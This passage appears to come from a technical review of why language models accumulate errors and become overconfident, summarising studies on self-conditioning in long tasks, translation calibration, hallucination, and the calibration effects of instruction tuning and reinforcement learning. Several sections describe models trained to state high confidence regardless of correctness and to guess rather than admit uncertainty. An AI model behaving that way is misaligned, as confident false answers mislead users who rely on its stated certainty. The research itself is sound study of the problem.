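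Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which generate reasoning before each answer, were the exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of the most probable continuation.
- The test deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

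Sinha and colleagues also found that Gemma3-12B, a model without built-in thinking, stayed accurate for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in its context. This supports the idea that ignoring old answers helps. Dropping old turns works for a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but it would not work for a task that depends on information in those turns.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as the share of errors rose. However, their context included artificial reasoning from every earlier turn, while the Qwen3 thinking models had none, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning or the lack of earlier reasoning protected the Qwen3 models. Telling Gemma3 models to check their previous total before continuing helped early on, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed.

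Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs in more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 33% in WebShop, an online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions. These rough estimates count runs in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, which could also happen because the task was too hard for it.

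### Tests on agents and a counter

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled version of the household test in November 2026. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ordinary ALFWorld runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Difficult tasks cause more failed actions and also have lower success rates, so this difference is weak evidence that the failed actions themselves reduced success.

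Wang and colleagues therefore stopped runs partway through and continued each one from the same point in several ways. In some, they inserted failed actions that had left the household unchanged, and in others, the same number of harmless turns with the same number of tokens. The model had the same number of actions left in every version. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell when they made the insertion a quarter of the way or halfway through.

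| Turns inserted | Failed actions, at a quarter | Harmless turns, at a quarter | Failed actions, at halfway | Harmless turns, at halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless turns did. This is good evidence that the content of the failures matters, but three harmless turns still lowered success by about two-thirds as much as three failed ones. The extra drop from failures also doesn't clearly grow with their number, as it would if each failure made the next more likely and the effects built up. Deleting two earlier failures raised success by 13.6 to 20 points, but some of that gain came from shortening the context.

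An experiment from October 2026 shows that an error can persist without leading to new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step ledger task. At each step, the model had to add two numbers, report earlier codes and write down how many records it had processed. Its answers, including mistakes, stayed in its context. Over 20 runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

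Serval then added 10 to one count, from about step 100, in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the false number and never corrected it. Every answer after the change was wrong when measured against the true count, but the model had added one correctly each time, so by Sinha and colleagues' measure it would have made no new mistakes. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

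In the same study, a harder task can easily be mistaken for error accumulation. The rate of first errors, in which the model either missed a repeated code or reported a new one as repeated, rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But the task also became harder, because codes could recur after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run. The model missed no more of the codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps in the second half of the run than in the first. It did report more new codes as repeated, possibly because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

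### Confusion or imitation

Arora and colleagues give the standard account, in which each bad token makes the context less like the training data and the next bad token more likely. In the alternative account, the model continues a faulty text with more faults because it has learned from human text that careless writing tends to stay careless, not because the context is unfamiliar.

| | Unfamiliar prefixes confuse the model | The model imitates its context |
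|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Should suffer less, because they generalise better | Should suffer as much or more, because they are better at picking up patterns |
| Most harmful prefixes | The strangest ones | Ones with a clear pattern of errors |
| Later mistakes | Of any kind | Similar to the earlier ones |

A small example shows how imitation could be the right prediction. Suppose that 90% of texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of their statements wrong, and 10% from careless ones, who get 20% wrong. With no text to go on, a perfect model should predict that 2.9% of statements will be wrong. If two of the first ten statements are wrong, there is an 89% chance that the writer is careless, and the model should predict an error rate of 18% from then on. If all ten are right, it should predict about 1.2%.

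Self-conditioning of this sort doesn't by itself make errors accumulate. A perfect model that samples freely would generate careful and careless texts in the same proportions as people do, so its average error rate would stay at 2.9% from the first statement to the last. The average rises only if something else, such as a poor fit to human text, adds mistakes that a careful writer wouldn't make. The model then continues as though a careless writer had made them, so imitation can amplify exposure bias.

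The results on scale suggest that imitation is a better explanation than confusion. If confusion were the main problem, the largest models should have been much less sensitive to errors in the running sum, just as they were much less sensitive to length. Sinha and colleagues connect the effect with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history of wrong totals is in effect a set of examples of how to get the sum wrong. However, larger models started from higher accuracy and had more room to drop, so a bigger drop would not necessarily mean that they were more prone to imitation.

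In the same study, when the earlier turns contained only answers, the Gemma3 models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. This is harder to explain by confusion, because nothing in those turns was wrong or strange. The models seem to have copied the format. Repetition loops also look more like copying than confusion. When a sentence of random words was repeated, Xu and colleagues' model gave its words a higher probability the second time, although such text is very unfamiliar.

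Imitation explains other findings less well. He and colleagues' model returned to grammatical sentences after a shuffled prefix, though imitation should have led it to keep producing shuffled words. It had trained only on Wikipedia, so it may never have learned that scrambled text tends to stay scrambled. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, harmless turns caused much of the damage, although they contained no mistakes to imitate. Serval similarly found that a block of irrelevant text before each step led to counting errors in all 20 runs, in a model that had otherwise counted perfectly.

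The success of thinking models fits both accounts. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own text, which would make its mistakes more familiar, but it also rewards correct answers over likely continuations, which would discourage imitation. A more direct test would vary unfamiliarity and error separately, for example by comparing correct totals in an odd format with wrong totals in the usual one. On present evidence, imitation is the better explanation for loops and the running sum. In agents, distraction by additional text seems to matter at least as much as imitation.

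More frequent mistakes do not necessarily mean more overconfidence. A model that imitates a careless bookkeeper should spread its probability over many possible totals, because nobody can predict which wrong number comes next. A model in a repetition loop should put almost all its probability on one word, and under greedy decoding that word does come next. Sinha and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, and Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities. Their experiments therefore show that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but not how confident the models were when they made them.

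## Token confidence during generation: evidence from translation

The most direct comparison of a model's confidence on correct prefixes and on prefixes it generated itself comes from machine translation. The models were much more overconfident during generation, as the overconfidence account predicts, but the comparison used a different standard of correctness in each condition. The translation systems date from around 2020 and are small, specialised networks, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation token by token. Far larger general-purpose models have since overtaken them.

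### Calibration on correct and generated prefixes

In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer with 88 million parameters on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on validation sentences was 1.39% when every prefix came from a human reference translation and 15.83% when the model continued its own translation.

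When the model was given correct prefixes, a prediction counted as right if it matched the next reference token. For generated text, the researchers used translation error rate (TER), which finds the fewest edits that turn the output into the reference. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a block of words. A generated token counted as right if it matched a reference token after these edits, and as wrong if the edits replaced or deleted it.

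Wang and colleagues also tested English to Japanese, with 1.9 million training pairs, and Chinese to English, with 20.6 million. Their graphs show the same pattern for both, with a small gap on correct prefixes and a much larger one during generation.

Tokens that the models generated with low confidence were right more often than their probabilities implied. This underconfidence was worse in the Japanese system than in the Chinese one, which the researchers attribute to its smaller training set. The 15.83% therefore includes some underconfidence, but most of it is probably overconfidence, because in a later test of the English–German model 39.7% of tokens counted as overconfident and 14.1% as underconfident.

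### How a perfect translator would score

The change of scoring rule can create a gap on its own. Suppose half the human translations of a German sentence are "The committee put off the vote until Monday" and the other half are "The committee postponed the vote until Monday." A perfect model gives each verb a probability of 0.5 and every other word a probability of 1.

With correct prefixes, this model is perfectly calibrated. At the verb, its confidence is 0.5 and it is right half the time. The next prefix contains the verb from the reference, so the model correctly predicts "off" with certainty after "put", and "the" after "postponed".

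Suppose the model writes "put off" during generation. Half the references use "postponed", and in those cases TER counts both "put" and "off" as errors. The model's confidence in "off" was 1, but its accuracy is 0.5. Averaged over the eight words, this gap gives an ECE of about 6%, even though the model has made no mistakes and its probabilities match the true ones exactly.

Real translations often differ in more than one word, so this effect could account for a substantial part of the measured difference, though how much is unknown. A useful control would give the model a second human translation as its prefix and score its predictions against the first translation with TER. Model-written text could not be the cause of any gap in that condition.

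TER can also count too many words as correct. If the model begins with "on Monday" and the reference ends with it, TER can move the phrase and count both words as correct. A sentence can open in many ways, so each opening may have a low probability even when its words match some in the reference. This may explain some of the underconfidence. Dinh and Niehues (2025, *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*) call generative models underconfident for a similar reason.

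Decoding may also cause overconfidence, because a candidate is more likely to win a beam search if the model has overestimated its probability. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) illustrates this with a sentence whose correct translation is "That's awesome".

| Candidate | First word | Second word | Total | Total if the first word were calibrated |
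|---|---|---|---|---|
| That's awesome | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| It's ok | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |

The model slightly overestimates the probability of "It's", and beam search with a width of two selects "It's ok". Greedy decoding would have chosen "That's" and produced the correct sentence. The miscalibration occurs at the first word, before the model has generated any prefix, so exposure bias did not cause it.

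In Wang and colleagues' English–German system, widening the beam from 10 to 100 raised the ECE only from 14.26% to 14.75%. A wider search therefore adds little calibration error, although their tables start at a beam of 10 and don't show how much error smaller beams add.

### Overconfidence and position

If errors accumulate and make the model overconfident, overconfidence should increase towards the end of a sentence. Wang and colleagues divided sentences into thirds and found overconfident tokens about equally common in each. Underconfident tokens were more common in the first third.

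This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it appears. The researchers sorted tokens into bins by confidence and labelled every token in a bin as overconfident if the bin's average confidence was well above its accuracy. They didn't compare confidence with accuracy separately in each third. The result therefore shows only that tokens with those levels of confidence occur throughout the sentence, and accuracy at a given confidence could still fall towards the end. Single sentences are also short, and the source sentence remains available at every step, so a translation model has more guidance than a model writing a long text from a brief prompt.

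### Label smoothing and model size

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the model is trained, even when it trains only on correct prefixes. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other tokens, which discourages extreme confidence. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues trained the English–German model with and without each. The results below are for a beam size of 10.

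| Training | BLEU | ECE in generation | Overconfident tokens | Underconfident tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.03 | 25.49% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Label smoothing only | 24.51 | 14.99% | 42.3% | 17.3% |
| Dropout only | 27.52 | 20.75% | 52.3% | 10.1% |
| Both | 27.65 | 14.26% | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Dropout and graduated smoothing | 27.76 | 5.07% | 29.1% | 31.6% |

The researchers developed graduated smoothing, which uses a model trained with ordinary smoothing to estimate confidence in each training token. They then trained a new model with strong smoothing for tokens whose confidence was above 0.7, none for those below 0.3, and the usual amount in between. This removed almost two-thirds of the calibration error without training the model on any text it had generated.

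That makes the ECE in generation a poor measure of exposure bias. Graduated smoothing left the mismatch between training and generation in place and mainly lowered confidence where it had been high. Afterwards, slightly more tokens counted as underconfident than overconfident. The table has no figures for correct prefixes, where the same change may have made the model underconfident. The translations improved by only 0.11 BLEU, so the miscalibration had apparently done little harm at this beam size. With a beam size of 100, they improved by 0.39 BLEU.

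Larger models translated better but were slightly worse calibrated. Doubling the width of both encoder and decoder raised BLEU from 27.65 to 28.66 and ECE from 14.26% to 16.09%. Widening only the encoder gave a BLEU of 28.97 and an ECE of 14.83%. If mistakes in the prefix were the main source of overconfidence, a model that made fewer of them should have been better calibrated. But the differences are small and come from models with at most 264 million parameters.

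### Miscalibration without the mismatch

Kumar and Sarawagi had already shown that translation models could be overconfident with correct prefixes. They tested six publicly available models, five recurrent networks and one transformer, and always supplied the reference translation up to the current token. Their version of the ECE, which covers the whole next-token distribution and weights each possible token by its probability, ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%.

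All five recurrent models were overconfident. When the English–Vietnamese model's confidence averaged 0.98, it was right only 82% of the time. The transformer, which was trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident. Wang and colleagues' low figure of 1.39% also comes from a smoothed model, so it partly reflects label smoothing, which happened to suit correct prefixes.

The worst-calibrated token was the one that ends the sentence. When one English–German model predicted it with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, only 60% of the predictions were right. Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models had no reliable signal of whether they had translated the whole source. They also found that calibration was usually worse when the model's attention was spread over many source words, because the output probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty in attention.

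Neither problem requires a flawed prefix, so some of the overconfidence in generation is probably ordinary miscalibration that is already present on human text.

### Fluent translations of something else

A translation model sometimes produces a fluent sentence unrelated to its source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suggested that teacher forcing contributes to these hallucinations by making the model rely too much on the words it has already generated and too little on the source.

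Researchers trained a German–English transformer on medical texts and tested it on texts about IT and law, the Koran, and film subtitles. It translated a sentence meaning "We found him" as "Do not pass it". A verse urging the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. Human annotators classed 33% to 35% of the translations from unfamiliar domains as hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts.

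Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, which samples whole translations from the model and favours those closer to the reference.

| Model | Medical BLEU | BLEU in other domains | Hallucinations in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| The same, after minimum risk training | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| With label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
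| The same, after minimum risk training | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Minimum risk training made no real difference on medical texts but reduced hallucinations elsewhere by about a fifth. Exposure bias may therefore do little harm on familiar material and more on unfamiliar material, where first mistakes are common. A benchmark drawn from the training domain would not show this effect. But minimum risk training changes both the prefixes the model trains on and the objective, which scores whole translations instead of single tokens. Either change could have produced the improvement.

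To examine confidence after a wrong start, Wang and Sennrich also had the model assign probabilities to the correct translations of out-of-domain sentences and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few tokens. After that, the model gave tokens in both sentences about the same probability, so once it has begun an unrelated sentence, that sentence falls little further behind the correct translation in probability. Minimum risk training increased the correct translation's advantage.

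This is some of the best evidence that a model can remain confident after making a mistake. The comparison favours the random sentences, though, because they came from the only domain the model had trained on, while the correct translations came from unfamiliar ones. Even a model that used its source properly would give familiar phrases a relatively high probability. With medical sources, the later tokens showed a similar trend, but the model gave the first few tokens of the correct translation so much more probability that it rarely started to hallucinate.

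The same pattern could explain why a wider beam can make translations worse. A wide beam is more likely to keep an unrelated sentence despite its improbable opening, and the high probability of its later words may then make it the highest-scoring candidate. With label smoothing, hallucinations rose from 27% at a beam size of 1 to 39% at a beam size of 50. After minimum risk training, they rose from 24% to 32%.

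Kumar and Sarawagi's results suggest that exposure bias is only part of this problem. They corrected their models' probabilities using only reference translations, with no generated prefixes. Widening the transformer's beam from 4 to 12 lowered its BLEU score by 1.2 points before the correction and by 0.4 points after it. The other models improved less, and one became slightly worse.

Hallucinations also have causes in the training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trace one type, which appears when the source is changed slightly, to rare training examples. They show that particular kinds of noise in the training corpus can produce other types, including translations detached from their source.

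Models also aren't always confident when they hallucinate. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured how widely four image-captioning models spread their probability when generating each word. The verbs that the models were most uncertain about were the most likely to be wrong. For a transformer, 3% of verbs in the least uncertain group described something that wasn't happening in the picture, compared with 44% in the most uncertain group. Token confidence during generation can therefore be too high on average and still help identify errors.

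### A larger gap for audio tokens

Exposure bias can do more harm when the tokens represent sound. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained small models to turn noisy speech into clean speech and tested three ways of converting audio into tokens. The table shows word error rates, which measure how much a speech recogniser's transcript of the output differs from its transcript of the clean recording, so lower is better. The last column is for a model of similar size that ignores its earlier output.

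| Audio tokens | Correct prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after extra training | No prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

With EnCodec and DAC, errors roughly doubled when the model continued its own output. Turning off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data removed most of this increase.

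Correct prefixes make the gap look larger than it is, because they contain the clean recording up to the moment before. That recording is what the model is supposed to work out, and it reveals a good deal about what comes next. The model without prefixes is a fairer comparison. Before the extra training, all three autoregressive models did worse than their counterparts that ignored earlier output, so their own prefixes made their output worse.

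Della Libera and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger for EnCodec and DAC because these systems represent each moment with several tokens, which the model predicts in parallel. If four tokens are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is 81%. A text model predicts one token at a time. WavLM, which also uses one token per moment in this experiment, had the smallest gap.

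The ability to recover from an error probably matters too. A writer can build a good sentence around an unexpected word, while an enhanced recording has to match one particular utterance. The models also had only about 20 million parameters and were trained on no more than a hundred hours of speech, so they probably made many more mistakes than a large text model would. The experiment measured output quality and didn't test whether the models were overconfident in their errors.

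### Confidence in large language models

Two recent studies of large language models come close to Wang and colleagues' comparison, but neither repeats it with a consistent scoring rule. One uses the same scoring rule throughout but does not compare human-written with model-written prefixes, while the other compares the two kinds of text but does not measure accuracy.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its correctness label the same and changed only the text before the answer. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. The average token probability was 0.73 after the prompt that originally produced the answer, and the models were overconfident in all 20 combinations. For the same answers after the bare question, the average was 0.15, and the models were underconfident in 18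 combinations. Human-written instructions can therefore turn underconfidence into overconfidence even when the prefix contains no mistakes.

The study also found signs of the selection effect that beam search can produce. Kim and Kang used a different prompt to get a second answer to each question from the same model. The two answers had almost the same probability after the bare question, but after the first prompt, the answer generated from that prompt scored 0.19 higher. Decoding had picked that answer because it was probable in that context, so it scores high when measured in the same context.

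Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models' probabilities on their own text and on human text. Their measure is

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(w)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(w)\bigr]$$

The first term is the entropy of the model's own text, and the second is the usual loss on human text. A perfect model would have a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model spreads its probability more widely over its own text than its loss on human text justifies, which Cao and colleagues interpret as underconfidence.

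They tested base models, which have had no instruction training, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text got longer, while the entropy of their own text rose well above that loss and kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found a similar drift in GPT-2.

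This is evidence of error accumulation, but it conflicts with the idea that a model's confidence rises steadily as its output drifts from human text. It also differs from Wang and colleagues' result, perhaps because of the decoding method. Beam search keeps to probable tokens, while plain sampling occasionally draws a rare one that raises the entropy of the predictions after it. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy in Cao and colleagues' tests. Without a measure of correctness, the gap doesn't show whether the rising uncertainty was excessive. If the text had become incoherent, a wide spread of probability may have been appropriate.

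The gap shrank only slowly as models got larger. For the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the fitted trends imply that ten times as many parameters reduce it by about a quarter for prose and by a little over half for code. Cao and colleagues suggest this may be because prose has a long tail of rare words and ideas, longer than that of code. However much text a model trains on, it will have seen some of them only once and won't continue them well.

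Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. In the largest models, the entropy ended up below the loss, which makes them overconfident by this measure.

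## Other causes of overconfidence in chat models

Much of today's overconfidence seems to arise in post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, base models are better calibrated than the chat models developers make from them. If teacher forcing were the main cause of overconfidence, base models should be the worst affected, because nearly all their training is teacher forcing.

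### Before and after instruction tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. It uses MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and takes the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. It tests the base models on plain text, and the tuned models on both plain text and the chat format, which divides a text into user and assistant turns. The table shows the ECE in each case.

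| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Average | 6.2% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. They also improved accuracy, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. The damage to calibration ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model, so it probably depends heavily on how developers do the tuning.

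These figures cover all four options, not just the one the model chose. If the four probabilities add up to about one, average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25%, so any overestimates must be offset by underestimates. The tuned models put too much probability on the options they favoured and too little on the others.

Teacher forcing could still contribute to overconfidence despite this comparison. Each answer is a single token that follows a human-written question, so the test doesn't measure how confident a model is after a long text of its own, which is the situation that exposure bias concerns. Instruction tuning also usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is teacher forcing on example answers. But the result does show that teacher forcing on a huge variety of text can leave a model fairly well calibrated on short answers.

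Base models are much worse at stating their confidence than at expressing it through the probabilities they assign to answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each option in turn and asked for a percentage, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% for base models and 61% for tuned models in the chat format. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at predicting answers, but probably little at stating its confidence in them as a percentage.

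### The same answer in a different turn

The chat format also affects a tuned model's confidence in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence as the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, as a stated percentage, and as a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many points higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

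| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's.

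The difference probably comes from the role assigned to the answer. The result resembles exposure bias because the models favored what appeared to be their own text, but unfamiliar or faulty prefixes can't explain it. The answer was the same in both turns, and the researchers inserted all four options, including ones the model would never have chosen. The wording also changed slightly, as the follow-up question referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

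Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat the presence of an answer in their own turn as a sign that there was good reason to give it. That would be a sensible inference in ordinary use, since Llama 3.1 8B gets 69% of these questions right in the chat format. But the experiment inserted every option, so only 25% of the inserted answers were right, and this mismatch may explain some of the extra calibration error. The effect also appeared, usually in a weaker form, on three sets of questions without listed options, so it doesn't come only from inserting every option.

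The effect could contribute to snowballing, in which a model generates claims to support a wrong answer but labels those same claims false in a new session. An easy remedy might be to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right.

### Rewards for confident answers

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to generate answers that score well. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to sound confident.

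Reward training could produce overconfidence even if the scores were always accurate. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that likelihood training matches a model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, while reward training favours whatever scores best.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, of which 70% have the answer A and 30% the answer B. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its expected loss under likelihood training is

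$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. If the model instead samples an answer and receives one point when it is right, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. Common algorithms limit the size of each update, which slows this drift but doesn't change its direction.

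Xie and colleagues' experiment supports only part of this argument. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on seven sets of questions, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

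| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. But expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both, and only DPO made confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how that earlier training affected its calibration.

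Xie and colleagues' results show that more likelihood training, in the form of supervised fine-tuning, can repair calibration. They had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, the model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

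However, this training differed from ordinary teacher forcing on human text. For mathematics and trivia, it used correct answers that the model had generated itself. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, the same kind of question the researchers used to measure confidence on those tasks.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy but left most confidence values close to 1, about where they were before training. This suggests that GRPO mainly failed to correct existing overconfidence, rather than adding to it.

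Another difference is that the GRPO models generated reasoning before answering, while the fine-tuned models gave only a decision. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the matching answer token is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning is wrong. The token's probability then mainly reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning. This overconfidence comes from the model conditioning on its own text, but it doesn't require poor prediction, because a person who had read the reasoning would expect the same token.

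### What the reward leaves out

A reward for correct answers alone leaves a model's stated confidence undetermined, much as the teacher-forcing loss leaves the prediction after "AB" undetermined in the two-string corpus. A model that adds "95% sure" to every answer gets the same reward as one that gives an accurate figure. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum, as the limiting case of rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence.

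If the reward doesn't determine the confidence a model states, that confidence depends heavily on the model's existing tendencies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained with GRPO was severely overconfident when stating its confidence.

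A different reward can change this without a different algorithm. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used GRPO with a reward that depends on the stated confidence $p$. A correct answer earns $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer has a probability $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $p$ equals its true chance $a$ of being right. The maximum is $a^2$, so the model also gains by becoming more accurate. On questions that required factual reasoning, the ECE fell from 38.3% to 4.9%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 52 points before training and by less than 5 afterwards. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident.

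Such a reward doesn't always work as well. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a similar reward, and its ECE fell, but the model still used only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Reinforcement learning adjusts the outputs that a model samples, and this model rarely sampled low confidence values.

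### Supervised fine-tuning can raise confidence too

Likelihood training doesn't always produce good calibration either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines twelve confidence measures on six models before and after supervised fine-tuning on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Fine-tuning made the measure worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, and better in 104.

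Confidence, measured as average token probability, tended to rise with each pass through the training data, whether or not the outputs improved. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of the test outputs between the first pass and the end of training, and the reverse happened for 12%. Rising confidence with falling quality was the more common mismatch in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Some exceptions were large, such as one model's translations into Afrikaans, where confidence fell while quality rose for 80% of outputs.

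These figures measure changes in confidence, not its absolute level. A model that started out underconfident could become better calibrated as its confidence rose. The study shows that token confidence can rise for reasons other than quality, but not how often fine-tuning made models overconfident, because it ranked outputs by confidence and didn't calculate an ECE.

One likely cause of overconfidence in chat models is that fine-tuning repeats a small set of examples, each with a single target answer. A model can keep lowering its loss on those examples by becoming more certain of them, and this certainty can carry over to similar outputs that are wrong. The argument that likelihood training makes a model's probabilities match the true frequencies applies to new data, not to examples the model has partly memorised. Pretraining is less prone to this problem because its data is much larger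 and more varied. Teacher forcing can therefore make a fine-tuned model overconfident even when exposure bias is not the cause.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also make false statements without any sign of doubt even if its token probabilities are well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and evaluation encourage this.

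They argue that a pretrained model will make errors wherever it can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. For example, a model may have no information about a person's date of birth. If it fits human text well, it will spread its probability over many dates, and the date it samples will probably be wrong. The model gave that date a suitably low probability, but the user sees only a plain statement. Exposure bias does not contribute to this error, because the error comes directly after a human-written question.

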